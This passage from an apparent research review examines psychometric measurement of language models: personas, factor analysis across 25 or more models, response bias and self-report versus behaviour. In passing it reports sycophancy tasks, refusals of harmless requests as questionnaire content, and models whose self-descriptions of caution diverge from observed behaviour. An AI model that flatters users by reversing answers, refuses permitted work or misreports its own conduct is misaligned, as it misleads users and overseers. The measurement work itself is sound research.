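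Asseri and Asseri also calculated the expected answer from the probabilities in each call, which removes the randomness of sampling. A model that always returned the same probabilities would show no variance between calls, even if its sampled answers differed. The value of 0.997 therefore measures how repeatable JEV's probabilities are, so it can't be compared with a figure based on sampled answers.

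Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared personas with the people they were based on. They built a persona from the background and values of each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as these personas, 15 attitude questions that the respondents had answered in the survey.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
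|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own variance that the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Predicted variance, where total human variance is 1 | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Effective number of dimensions across 15 questions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The first two rows imply that the total variance of the models' answers was roughly 89% and 64% of the human variance. Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but the persona explained far more of the variation. Running the same persona again did not make up for the missing individual differences, because it added only 12% as much variation as the persona left unexplained in people.

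Some of the unexplained variation in people's answers is measurement error. If error made up half the total variance, the persona would predict about 38% of the rest (0.192/0.5), still well below the models' shares. Suchecki and Florès also found that the gap persisted when they allowed for human reliability as low as 0.5.

The effective number of dimensions, which summarizes the eigenvalues, would be 15 if the 15 questions were uncorrelated and 1 if they all correlated perfectly. Random error in people's answers raises this number, so the difference between 10 and 5 may overstate how much structure the models lack. Even so, a factor analysis of such personas would probably find stronger correlations and fewer factors than a factor analysis of the people they represent. This could help explain why Petrov and colleagues found much higher correlations between traits for generic personas than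 for people.

The models' answers also resembled group averages more than individuals' answers. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, and at 0.28 with the answer of the actual person the persona was based on. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. The questions were about attitudes, and results may differ for personality items.

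### Questionnaires and free text

Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 personas, which were assigned low, neutral or high levels of the Big Five traits. Each persona completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and wrote three self-introductions. In seven of the models, assigned levels and questionnaire scores had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Personas with high and low levels differed by 4 to 14 standard deviations, whereas groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 on Big Five traits.

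The self-introductions were much less consistent. Xiao and colleagues measured seven linguistic features of each text and calculated the share of variation that lay between personas (the ICC). The average ICC across features ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, depending on the model, so in most models more than half the variation was between texts by the same persona.

One likely reason is that the questionnaire measures qualities that the description specifies, while the description leaves most features of writing style open. Writing text also takes many more random draws than giving a rating, and early words affect later ones, so two self-introductions by the same persona can diverge.

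Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' results suggest that what researchers measure in the text matters more. Their models also wrote first-person stories about a working day, and three of the seven models rated all the stories for ADHD symptoms. Persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in these ratings, even though the stories were free text. The ratings covered the symptoms in the persona descriptions, and the personas differed widely, so we would expect a high share.

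A persona's text can also become less consistent during a conversation. In a second experiment, the personas talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, ratings of the high-ADHD persona's text fell by 3.5 points, while its questionnaire score rose by 0.2. A questionnaire item may direct the model back to the persona description, whereas ordinary conversation adds text largely unrelated to it. A stable questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence that the persona behaves consistently.

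Some of the difference between questionnaires and text comes from averaging. A trait score combines several items, whereas the ICC for text is based on single self-introductions. Averaging three self-introductions would raise an ICC from 0.17 to 0.38, or from 0.51 to 0.76. Researchers who want to factor-analyse features of text should therefore collect several texts from each persona.

### Is a persona an individual?

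Statistically, a persona is a unit inside one model. Differences between personas are differences between characters that the same parameters produce. Whether to call them differences between individuals depends on what the researcher wants to study.

If a researcher wants to study a simulated population, for example to test a questionnaire before giving it to people, each persona can count as an individual. It has its own average answer to every item, and repeated runs vary around that average, as a person's answers would vary around a true score. Factor analysis then describes how the personas differ, as R-technique does for people. The results apply to the population from which the researcher drew the persona descriptions, and their relevance to real people depends on how well the personas represent those people.

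If the target is the model, the differences between personas lie within one individual. The table resembles P-technique data from a diary study, with personas in place of evenings. But the evenings come from a person's ordinary life, while a researcher can write any persona, including one that no user would request. The variance across personas shows how much instructions can change the model's answers, which may have little to do with how much those answers vary in normal use.

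A closer comparison is one person filling in the same questionnaire for 1,000 fictional characters. The correlations would reflect that person's beliefs about which traits go together, which psychologists call an implicit personality theory. Suchecki and Florès similarly describe the model as a judge who works from a few cues. If the talkative characters also tend to be cheerful, the model associates the two traits in characters, but its own default answers could still be talkative without being cheerful.

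In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' data, personas that scored higher on the ADHD questionnaire also showed more symptoms in their stories, but this relation did not hold for the models' default behaviour. Without a persona, the models averaged 14.7 on the questionnaire. Linear interpolation between the low and moderate personas gives a story rating of about 12 for that score, but the actual rating was 2.2.

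Default answers also need not fall among the personas' answers. Asseri and Asseri placed JEV's answers on six dimensions of cultural values and drew a line from the average American persona to the average Saudi one. In English, the answers without a persona lay 61.5 points from the American average, but almost all of that distance was at right angles to the line, so they were not a mixture of the two nationalities' answers.

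With either target, the personas show how one model connects descriptions with answers. Another model might connect the same descriptions with different answers. To study how models differ, a researcher has to treat the models themselves as respondents.

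## What does factor analysis show when each model is one respondent?

A table with one row per model is closer to the data of ordinary personality research than a table of runs or personas is. Each model has its own parameters, so models, like people, differ in how they tend to answer before the questionnaire begins. Researchers choose which models to include, but they don't write the models' traits into the prompts. They can also estimate each model's average answers precisely by repeating every item in fresh contexts, where runs are independent. Factor analysis of these averages is R-technique with models in place of people.

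Researchers first used this design to study abilities. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) factor-analysed many models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that a few broad factors accounted for much of the variation. A model that always chose the same option would score badly on a benchmark, because the questions have correct answers, but on a personality questionnaire the same habit can look like a strong trait.

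### Few models, and many of them related

Twenty-five models can differ along at most 24 independent dimensions, however many items they answer. With 240 items, the correlation matrix has 240 eigenvalues that add up to 240, but at most 24 of them can be above zero. Those 24 average 10, so the rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 is useless here.

The models are also related to one another, so a sample of them is a bit like a sample of people that includes many siblings. A developer often releases several sizes of a model, trained on much of the same data and with the same post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models from different developers learn from overlapping web text, and some also learn from text that other models wrote.

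One developer's decision can then affect several rows. Suppose a company trains its models to be cautious and to write long answers. If four of its models are in the sample, caution and length will tend to correlate, even if other companies' models show no such connection. If the four models gave identical answers, they would provide no more information than one.

Models from the same family can also be quite different. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most similar profiles. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were also fairly similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly different. Counting every model as a separate respondent would overstate the information from the Claude pair.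 Counting each family once would avoid this but discard a real difference between the Gemini models. Meyer and colleagues count different sizes separately because they regard each as a distinct trained system.

### Five factors from 25 models

Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation at a temperature of 1.

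Thirty runs are enough to estimate a model's average answers well. For the seven models with available answer probabilities, which give the exact averages without sampling, the sampled and exact averages correlated at 0.999.

Contreras used half of the runs to look for factors in the 240 statements and the other half to check them. Each half had 375 rows, weighted so that every model counted as one respondent. Because every model has the same number of rows, the weights change only the number of respondents used in the analysis, not the correlations or loadings.

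He kept five factors and 100 of the 240 statements:

| Factor | Items | How a high-scoring model describes itself | Correlation with people's ratings of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers, engages | 0.18 |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
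| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.40 |

Contreras chose five factors partly by judgement, after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. Parallel analysis suggested 19, but he regards most of these as small effects of the method. If the random tables in the parallel analysis had 375 independent rows, their largest eigenvalue would have been only about 3.2. Chance differences between 25 models can produce larger eigenvalues, so this comparison could make many accidental dimensions look real.

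Contreras then averaged each model's runs and repeated the analysis on the resulting table of 25 rows and 240 columns. The factors were almost identical to the original ones. Their Tucker congruence, which measures how similar the loadings are and equals 1 for a perfect match, was at least 0.990. The models' factor scores correlated with the original scores at 0.999 or more.

The table of averages contains no differences between runs, so the five factors must describe differences between models. This confirms what we would expect from independent fresh-context runs, since random variation between them can weaken the correlations between items but not create them. The repeated analysis adds little evidence that the factors would appear in a different set of models.

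### What 25 rows can support

The split into halves has the same limitation. The factors had congruences of at least 0.957 between the halves, but both halves contain the same 25 models. The comparison therefore tests whether 15 runs are enough to measure these models, not whether 25 models are enough to represent others.

If the models' averages on different items were unrelated, there would be no factor to find, but with 25 models and 240 items the largest eigenvalue would still be around 17. About 30 items would load at 0.40 or more on the first factor by chance. These items would have an average correlation of about 0.27 and a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9, because the analysis picks out items that happen to correlate across these models. New runs of the same models would reproduce much of this pattern, but new models would not.

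Contreras's factors are unlikely to be entirely accidental, because the alphas of 0.930 to 0.974 imply average correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 among the items in each factor. But selecting the items probably raised the alphas, and recalculating them from the other half of the runs does not remove this effect.

The most informative check was to remove one developer's models at a time. At least 90% of the retained items stayed on their original factor whichever developer was removed. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for Verbosity fell to 0.611, so that factor depends heavily on four related models. Each reduced sample still shares at least 21 models with the full sample, so a stricter test would be to look for the factors separately in two sets of models with no developer in common, though with 12 or 13 models in each set, the loadings would be imprecise. Contreras does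 not claim that the five factors are independent of his choice of models.

The five-factor model also fitted poorly, meaning that the factors did not account well for the correlations between items. On a fit index where 0.95 is the usual threshold, it scored 0.528 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.646 when items could load on several. Contreras notes that broad personality factors often fit badly and relies on congruence instead. But high congruence means that the same loadings recur, which can happen even if five factors leave much of the correlation between items unexplained.

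The poor fit is hard to interpret with so few models. There may be more than five real dimensions, or much of the misfit may come from chance correlations between items, which are typically around 0.20 in either direction with 25 respondents. These chance correlations would persist in the second half of the runs because the models are the same.

The small sample also limits the evidence that the factors differ from the Big Five. The models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire too. None of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scores was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest was 0.53. With 25 models, the strongest correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so some of the factors could overlap substantially with Big Five traits.

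Contreras ranked the models on the same candidate dimensions twice, once by their ratings of statements and once by their choices in the scenarios. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A factor found in one kind of item may therefore not apply to the other, even though both rely on the models' descriptions of their own behaviour.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

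To compare the self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. People and the three rating models broadly agreed about which models were verbose, guarded and so on, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and people's ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

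Guardedness is the clearest case of disagreement, since people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity came closest to agreement, at 0.40, but its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the scores hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

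For a single factor, 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average across all five factors is stronger evidence. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, similarly found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans did not match their behaviour in practical tasks. Some of the correlations were negative.

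The factors can still be real despite a gap of this kind. Models may differ consistently in how they describe themselves, perhaps because developers train them to do so. But a factor called "guardedness" would then describe models' answers about caution, not necessarily how often they refuse requests.

### Separating traits from response bias

Even as a description of answers, a factor can be misleading. Meyer and colleagues tested whether differences between models depend on what the items say or on a tendency to favour one end of the scale. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 46 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and ten proprietary ones. The models answered each item in a fresh context at temperature zero. The analysis assumes that model i answers item j according to

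xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the model's trait level, bᵢ is its response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

On a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a model with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. A scale with only items like the first would give both models the same score.

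Apart from noise, a model's average answer is θᵢ + bᵢ on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ on the reverse-keyed ones. A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. Across models, the covariance of the two averages is therefore

Cov(forward, reverse) = σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)

If models differ mainly in their traits, the covariance is negative. If they differ more in their biases, it is positive. This holds even if trait and bias are correlated, because the extra terms cancel out. If they are uncorrelated and noise is negligible, the correlation ρ between the averages also gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

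σ²(bias) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(trait)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the 56 models, the correlations were positive for all five traits, from 0.61 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion, which puts the share due to bias at 81 to 90%. Among people, the corresponding correlations were strongly negative, which puts the share due to bias at 9 to 16%. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the models' correlations were 0.55 to 0.74, and the share due to bias was still 78 to 87%.

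Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree. It also excludes social desirability, because a model that describes itself favourably will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and this method counts that pattern as part of the trait. The trait share may therefore include differences in how favourably developers have trained their models to describe themselves.

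More capable models had less bias, but the evidence is uneven. Among the open-weight models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25), and none of these correlations was significant. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to show whether the remaining differences between them come mainly from bias.

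A bias of this size would change the result of a factor analysis. Suppose the systematic variance in each answer is 1, with 0.85 from bias and 0.15 from the trait. After the researcher flips the scores of the reverse-keyed items, the covariance is 0.15 + 0.85 = 1 between two items with the same keying and 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 between two items with opposite keying. Factor analysis would then separate the items by their keying, even though they were all written to measure the same trait.

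On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the bias would look like a trait. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk. Where none or almost none of the items were reverse-keyed, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. Where the keying was balanced, the average correlation was close to zero. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

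Contreras reverse-keyed about half of his statements, but this does not fully protect his factors from the effects of a general tendency to agree. When he calculated alpha, he reversed any item that loaded negatively on its factor. A factor that reflected only a tendency to agree would therefore have all its items scored in the same direction and a high alpha. Boldness and Verbosity also kept few items with negative loadings, and Contreras advises treating them as scales without reverse-keyed items.

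Bias may not explain all five factors. If each model had one overall tendency to agree, this would add only one dimension, and Guardedness was almost uncorrelated with the other four factors. But several different biases could add more dimensions, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more consistent within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks.

### When models hardly differ

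In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) measured how large the differences between models are, which the share due to bias does not show. They compared how well the items of five Big Five questionnaires suited language models, then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

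The other 97% lies within models and can come from several sources. A model may score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, respond differently to two items on the same scale, or give a different answer when asked the same item again. The interpretation depends on how much each of these contributes, which the 3% figure does not show.

Suppose every model scores about 4.5 on agreeableness and 1.5 on neuroticism. If the total variance includes this gap between traits, the share of variance between models will be small even if each model's scores are perfectly repeatable. A researcher could still measure the small differences between models. If the 97% came from random variation between runs instead, a researcher could learn almost nothing about a particular model from one set of answers.

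Other studies suggest that random variation is not the main reason, at least for models with post-training. In Contreras's study, factor scores from one half of the runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the other half. Models without post-training may be less consistent, as they were in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. To settle the question for the 244 models, researchers would need to divide each trait's variance into parts due to models, items, prompts and repeated answers.

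Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Post-training is one possible explanation, since their comparisons suggest that it shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. In a hypothetical sample, half the models have had post-training, which raises both agreeableness and conscientiousness by one point. The two traits are unrelated within each half, where each has a standard deviation of 0.15, but they correlate at 0.92 across the whole sample.

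In this example, one difference in how the models were made accounts for the whole correlation. Response bias could also make traits merge into one factor if their scales have few reverse-keyed items. Repeating the factor analysis on post-trained models alone, with balanced keying, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Stable differences that are not traits

A model may also react in a consistent way to particular items without having any of the traits that the questionnaire measures. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such reactions in ratings of single words. Ten open-weight models rated a vocabulary of more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word is. They gave each rating five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings. The analysis divides each rating as follows:

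yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

In this equation, i is the word, j is the model and k is the repetition. The overall average is μ, and τᵢ is how far the models as a group rate the word above or below that average. Kriegmair and Wulff call τᵢ "trait", but it is a property of the word, not of any model. The model's response bias, βⱼ, raises or lowers all its ratings. Its idiosyncrasy, ιᵢⱼ, is its own stable reaction to that word, and εᵢⱼₖ is random variation between repetitions.

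Suppose the models generally rate "engineer" as slightly masculine, but one model rates it as strongly masculine every time, although it doesn't give higher ratings to words in general. Without the repetitions, the researchers could not tell this idiosyncrasy apart from a chance answer.

Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. Agreement between models accounted for 32.1%, which leaves about 51% for response bias and random variation together. A model's idiosyncrasies on one property were easier to predict from its own idiosyncrasies on the other 13 properties than from those of other models, so they seem to form a pattern specific to the model.

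Some of this may still be a response style. The equation removes only a bias that shifts all of a model's ratings by the same amount. If a model gives more extreme ratings than the other models, higher for words they rate high and lower for words they rate low, the difference depends on the word and counts as idiosyncrasy.

A personality trait is a pattern of idiosyncrasy that extends across related items. An anxious model gives higher answers than other models to "I worry about things" and similar items, and lower answers to "I keep my cool" and similar items. A model can also have many stable reactions to single items outside this pattern. Factor analysis treats most of these as unexplained variance, because its factors represent influences that several items share. Kriegmair and Wulff can therefore find substantial individuality in models even though Meyer and colleagues find little variation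 in Big Five traits.

### How far do the results conflict?

Shao and colleagues' study of nine models seems at first to contradict Zierahn and colleagues. It found significant differences between models on 19 of 20 dimensions of personality, morality and social attitudes. Statistical classifiers given only the answers to the items identified the model that produced them 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Classifiers trained on answers in English could still identify models from answers in Chinese up to 78% of the time.

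But models can be easy to recognise without differing in their traits. A model that answers 4 to almost everything would stand out, and so would one that gives unusual answers to a few items. Small differences are also enough if they recur in every run. The classifiers show that the nine models' answers are distinctive and repeatable, but not whether the differences come from traits, response bias or idiosyncrasies.

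Some invented numbers show how the findings could fit together. Suppose the variance in a large set of individual answers divides like this:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some items receive higher answers than others from all models | 55% |
| Random variation between runs | 25% |
| Models' stable reactions to particular items | 17% |
| Models' response biases | 2.5% |
| Models' trait levels | 0.5% |

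Traits and biases together make up 3% of the total, and bias accounts for 83% of that 3%. Idiosyncrasy makes up 17% of the total, and with enough items it would make the models easy to tell apart. The real studies used different models and questions, so we can't simply combine their percentages. But because the percentages are shares of different totals, a small share of one total is compatible with a large share of another.

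Shao and colleagues also correlated the 20 dimensions with each other, which comes closer to factor analysis. They used 90 rows, one for each combination of model, language and repetition, and drew a network of the significant correlations of at least 0.30. If each model is one respondent, the sample is nine rather than 90, and a correlation would need to be about 0.67 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. The network therefore describes these nine models and is weak evidence about how the dimensions are related in models generally.

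Their results also suggest that some models may be more likely than others to answer as if they had feelings and a social life. The models gave no valid answer to 13% of items after up to five attempts, with rates ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They failed to answer 36% of the items on one extraversion scale but less than 4% of those on dominance or sadistic impulses. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the main dimension on which 50 models differed across 45 questionnaires separated items about rich experience, such as bodily sensations and felt emotions, from other items. Such a factor could combine items from many human traits because the items are all written as if the respondent is a person.

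Researchers still disagree about what the repeatable differences mean. Shao and colleagues treat them as behavioural signatures of the models, while Meyer and colleagues regard apparent psychological profiles as largely an artefact of the questionnaires. Applying the test of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to Contreras's data would help, because the data are public and come from items written for chatbots. A clearly negative correlation between the two kinds of item across his 25 models would suggest that models differ in what they report about themselves when the questions are written for them, while a clearly positive one would extend Meyer and colleagues' conclusion beyond questionnaires designed for people.

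## Do relations within a model match relations between models?

Contreras's five factors describe how 25 models differ from one another, but they may not describe how any one of those models varies. All results are sure to carry over between these two levels only if the process is ergodic, which requires stationarity (no change over time) and homogeneity (the same statistical model, with the same parameters, for every respondent). Language models can meet the stationarity condition far more easily than people can, but different models hardly ever meet the homogeneity condition.

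### Ergodic over runs, uninformative about other models

Stationarity holds almost by construction when the parameters and prompt are fixed and every item gets a fresh context, because the model assigns the same probabilities to the answers on the first run and on the thousandth. Homogeneity also holds if the population consists of copies of that model. Apart from chance, asking one copy 1,000 times would give the same averages and variances as asking 1,000 copies once each, and the covariances between items would be zero in both cases.

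This kind of ergodicity reveals nothing about other models. Consider two sets of three models, with these average answers to "I am talkative" and "I am cheerful":

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| Second set | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | −1 |

Suppose both sets include the same model B. Its runs average 3 on both items, and its answers to them are uncorrelated. Even a million runs of model B would not show whether talkative models tend to be cheerful.

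Homogeneity requires respondents to share the parameters of the statistical model, such as averages and loadings, not the neural network's weights. Fifty personas given to one language model share the whole network, but they are not homogeneous if some are more extraverted than others. Two language models with entirely different networks would be homogeneous if their answers had the same distributions.

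Stationarity fails if the provider changes the model during a study. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-3.5 released a few months apart. The personas' values were slightly less stable in the newer version in all the experiments. The researchers could treat the two versions as different respondents because they had different names, but this is impossible when a provider updates a model without announcing it.

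Stationarity also fails within a conversation, because each turn changes the input for the next. Separate conversations with the same starting point can still follow the same distribution, even though the tenth answer in each has a different distribution from the first answer.

Fresh-context runs under one prompt have no correlations to compare with those between models. To compare the two levels, a researcher has to vary something within each model, such as its settings, the wording or the preceding conversation. The within-model relation then describes how the model's responses change with that particular variation.

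### Self-reports and behaviour in 11 models

The most direct comparison of the two levels comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task and then gave them the task in the same conversation. The questionnaire followed the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which people's intentions and attitudes towards a specific action predict whether they will do it. Each questionnaire asked about one of two strategies:

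| Task | Behaviour | Strategies in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | How many cards the model turns over, at the risk of losing its winnings | Loss-averse or gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | How often it changes its answer to a moral dilemma when the user suggests the opposite | Independent judgement or deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | How confident it is in its answers to factual questions, and whether this changes when asked again | Calibrated confidence or stable confidence |
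| Implicit bias | How far its sorting of words into groups follows stereotypes | Unbiased or fast and intuitive |

For example, a model rated from 1 to 7 how far it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy. The researchers tested each model in 27 settings, combining three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts. With two strategies per task, each model supplied about 54 rows per task. The researchers correlated the self-reports with a score for how closely the behaviour matched the strategy in the questionnaire.

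The average correlation within a model was 0.25, but the averages for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These averages include the implicit-bias task, where the researchers expected a negative correlation because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Without that task, the averages for Haiku and Sonnet would be about 0.90 and −0.37, so the task does not account for the difference between them.

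On the honesty task, attitude and behaviour correlated at 0.97 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If attitude and behaviour were unrelated, 54 independent rows would typically give a correlation of around 0.14 in either direction. The rows were not fully independent, since they repeated the same few settings, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise. Homogeneity therefore fails in a stronger sense than a difference in averages, because the same two measures are related in opposite directions in two models from one developer.

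### Estimating the two relations separately

To compare relations within models with relations between them, Kocielnik and colleagues used a regression named after the economist Yair Mundlak. It splits each self-report into two parts:

yₘᵢ = β₀ + β(within) × (xₘᵢ − x̄ₘ) + β(between) × x̄ₘ + εₘᵢ

Here xₘᵢ is the self-report of model m in condition i, x̄ₘ is that model's average self-report, and yₘᵢ is its behaviour. If a model's self-reported intention averages 5 and is 6 in one condition, the regression uses 5 as the average and 1 as the deviation. The within slope shows how behaviour changes when a model's self-report is above its own average. The between slope shows how behaviour differs between models with higher and lower averages.

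An ordinary regression would enter only the 6 and estimate a single slope, which would mix the two relations as a pooled correlation does.

Before estimating the slopes, Kocielnik and colleagues standardised the self-reports and behaviour scores. They also adjusted the standard errors for the fact that rows from the same model are related. These are the results for intention, with 95% confidence intervals:

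| Task | Within slope | Between slope |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.54) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.43) |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 (0.09 to 0.98) | 0.16 (−0.25 to 0.57) |
| Honesty | 0.51 (0.15 to 0.87) | 0.13 (−0.35 to 0.62) |
| Implicit bias | −0.63 (−0.79 to −0.47) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) |

Each pair of slopes has the same sign, but the two are similar in size only in the card game. For sycophancy and honesty, the within slope is three to four times as large as the between slope, but the intervals for the between slopes are wide enough to include the within slopes, so the relations could still be equal. For honesty, attitude gives much the same result as intention, with a within slope of 0.47 and a between slope of 0.14. The slopes clearly differ only in the implicit-bias task.

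### What does a model's average mean here?

The between slopes are hard to interpret because each model's average combines its ratings of two opposed strategies. A model that rates its intention to be loss-averse at 6 and its intention to be gain-seeking at 2 has an average of 4, and so does a model with the reverse ratings. Averaging removes the preference and leaves a tendency to agree with either strategy, which is a form of response bias.

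The behaviour score has the same problem. Turning over many cards raises the score for the gain-seeking strategy but lowers it for the loss-averse one. If a model turns over the same number of cards after either questionnaire, its high score for one strategy offsets its low score for the other. The average therefore measures how much the model adapts to the questionnaire rather than how many risks it takes.

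The between slope of 0.24 in the card game therefore means that models which agreed more with both strategies also followed them more closely. It does not show that models which prefer risk take more risks. A researcher could test that by relating each model's preference for one strategy over the other to the average number of cards it turns over.

Further results support this reading. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the tasks in separate conversations, without first giving a questionnaire about a strategy. The same behaviour then counted once in each direction, so every model should have had the same average score. The between slope should therefore have been zero, and it was 0.00 for all three tasks with opposed strategies.

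### How much comes from the opposed strategies?

The within-model correlations also depend heavily on the two versions of the questionnaire. When self-reports were plotted against behaviour, the honesty, sycophancy and implicit-bias results formed two separate clusters, one for each strategy, so these correlations mostly reflect the difference between the clusters. The card game was the only case where self-reports and behaviour also rose together among rows about the same strategy.

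A step of this kind can produce a strong correlation even if behaviour never changes. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them intuitively at 2. Its sorting scores 0.8 for stereotyping both times, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behaviour then scores 0.2 for following the unbiased strategy and 0.8 for following the intuitive one. The higher intention goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1.

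This could explain much of the negative result for implicit bias, because the models' sorting hardly changed from one strategy to the other. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that models reporting stronger intentions to avoid bias show more of it. The correlation is good evidence that models endorse unbiased sorting and still sort by stereotype, but not that stronger intentions go with more bias.

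To check whether the results came from a general tendency to agree, the researchers calculated difference scores. For each model and setting, they subtracted the self-report about one strategy from the self-report about the other, and did the same for the behaviour. They then correlated the two differences across 297 pairs, 27 from each of the 11 models. For intention, the results were:

- **Card game:** the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46.
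- **Sycophancy:** it fell from 0.47 to −0.02.
- **Implicit bias:** it changed from −0.59 to 0.16.
- **Honesty:** it changed from 0.56 to −0.19, but calibrated confidence and stable confidence are not opposites, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

The check supports a relation between intentions and behaviour only in the card game. For sycophancy, the strategy in the questionnaire affected the models' behaviour, but larger differences in stated intention did not go with larger differences in behaviour.

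Even the card-game result is not purely a within-model relation. Subtraction removes a model's general tendency to agree, but not differences in how strongly models react to the strategies. If some models change both their intentions and their play a lot while others change neither, the 297 pairs will correlate even if intentions and play are unrelated across settings within each model.

### A difference between levels in the Big Five

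The models also answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, which did not mention either strategy. The researchers tested two traits against each task, and all eight within slopes were between −0.05 and 0.05. But models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, with a between slope of 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) in the expected direction. The within slope gives no support for expecting a single model to play more cautiously when it describes itself as more neurotic.

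The slopes within models are flat because most of the variation in each model's scores was noise, which could predict little. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the same settings in another conversation, the two neuroticism scores correlated at only 0.10 within a model, and the two openness scores at 0.01. The models may differ in something stable that affects their play, but these data can't show what would happen if one model's neuroticism changed.

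The between slope is uncertain because it comes from only 11 models and is the most favourable of eight slopes. Another slope was almost as clear but in the unexpected direction, with models that described themselves as more open showing more stereotyped sorting. Standard errors adjusted for related rows also tend to be too small with so few models.

With 11 models, a correlation between their averages has to reach about 0.60 to be significant. The roughly 280 rows in each Big Five regression help estimate those averages but do not add models. The sample also includes two models each from the Claude, Llama and Qwen families, so it may contain even less independent information. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that their test of differences between models has too little statistical power.

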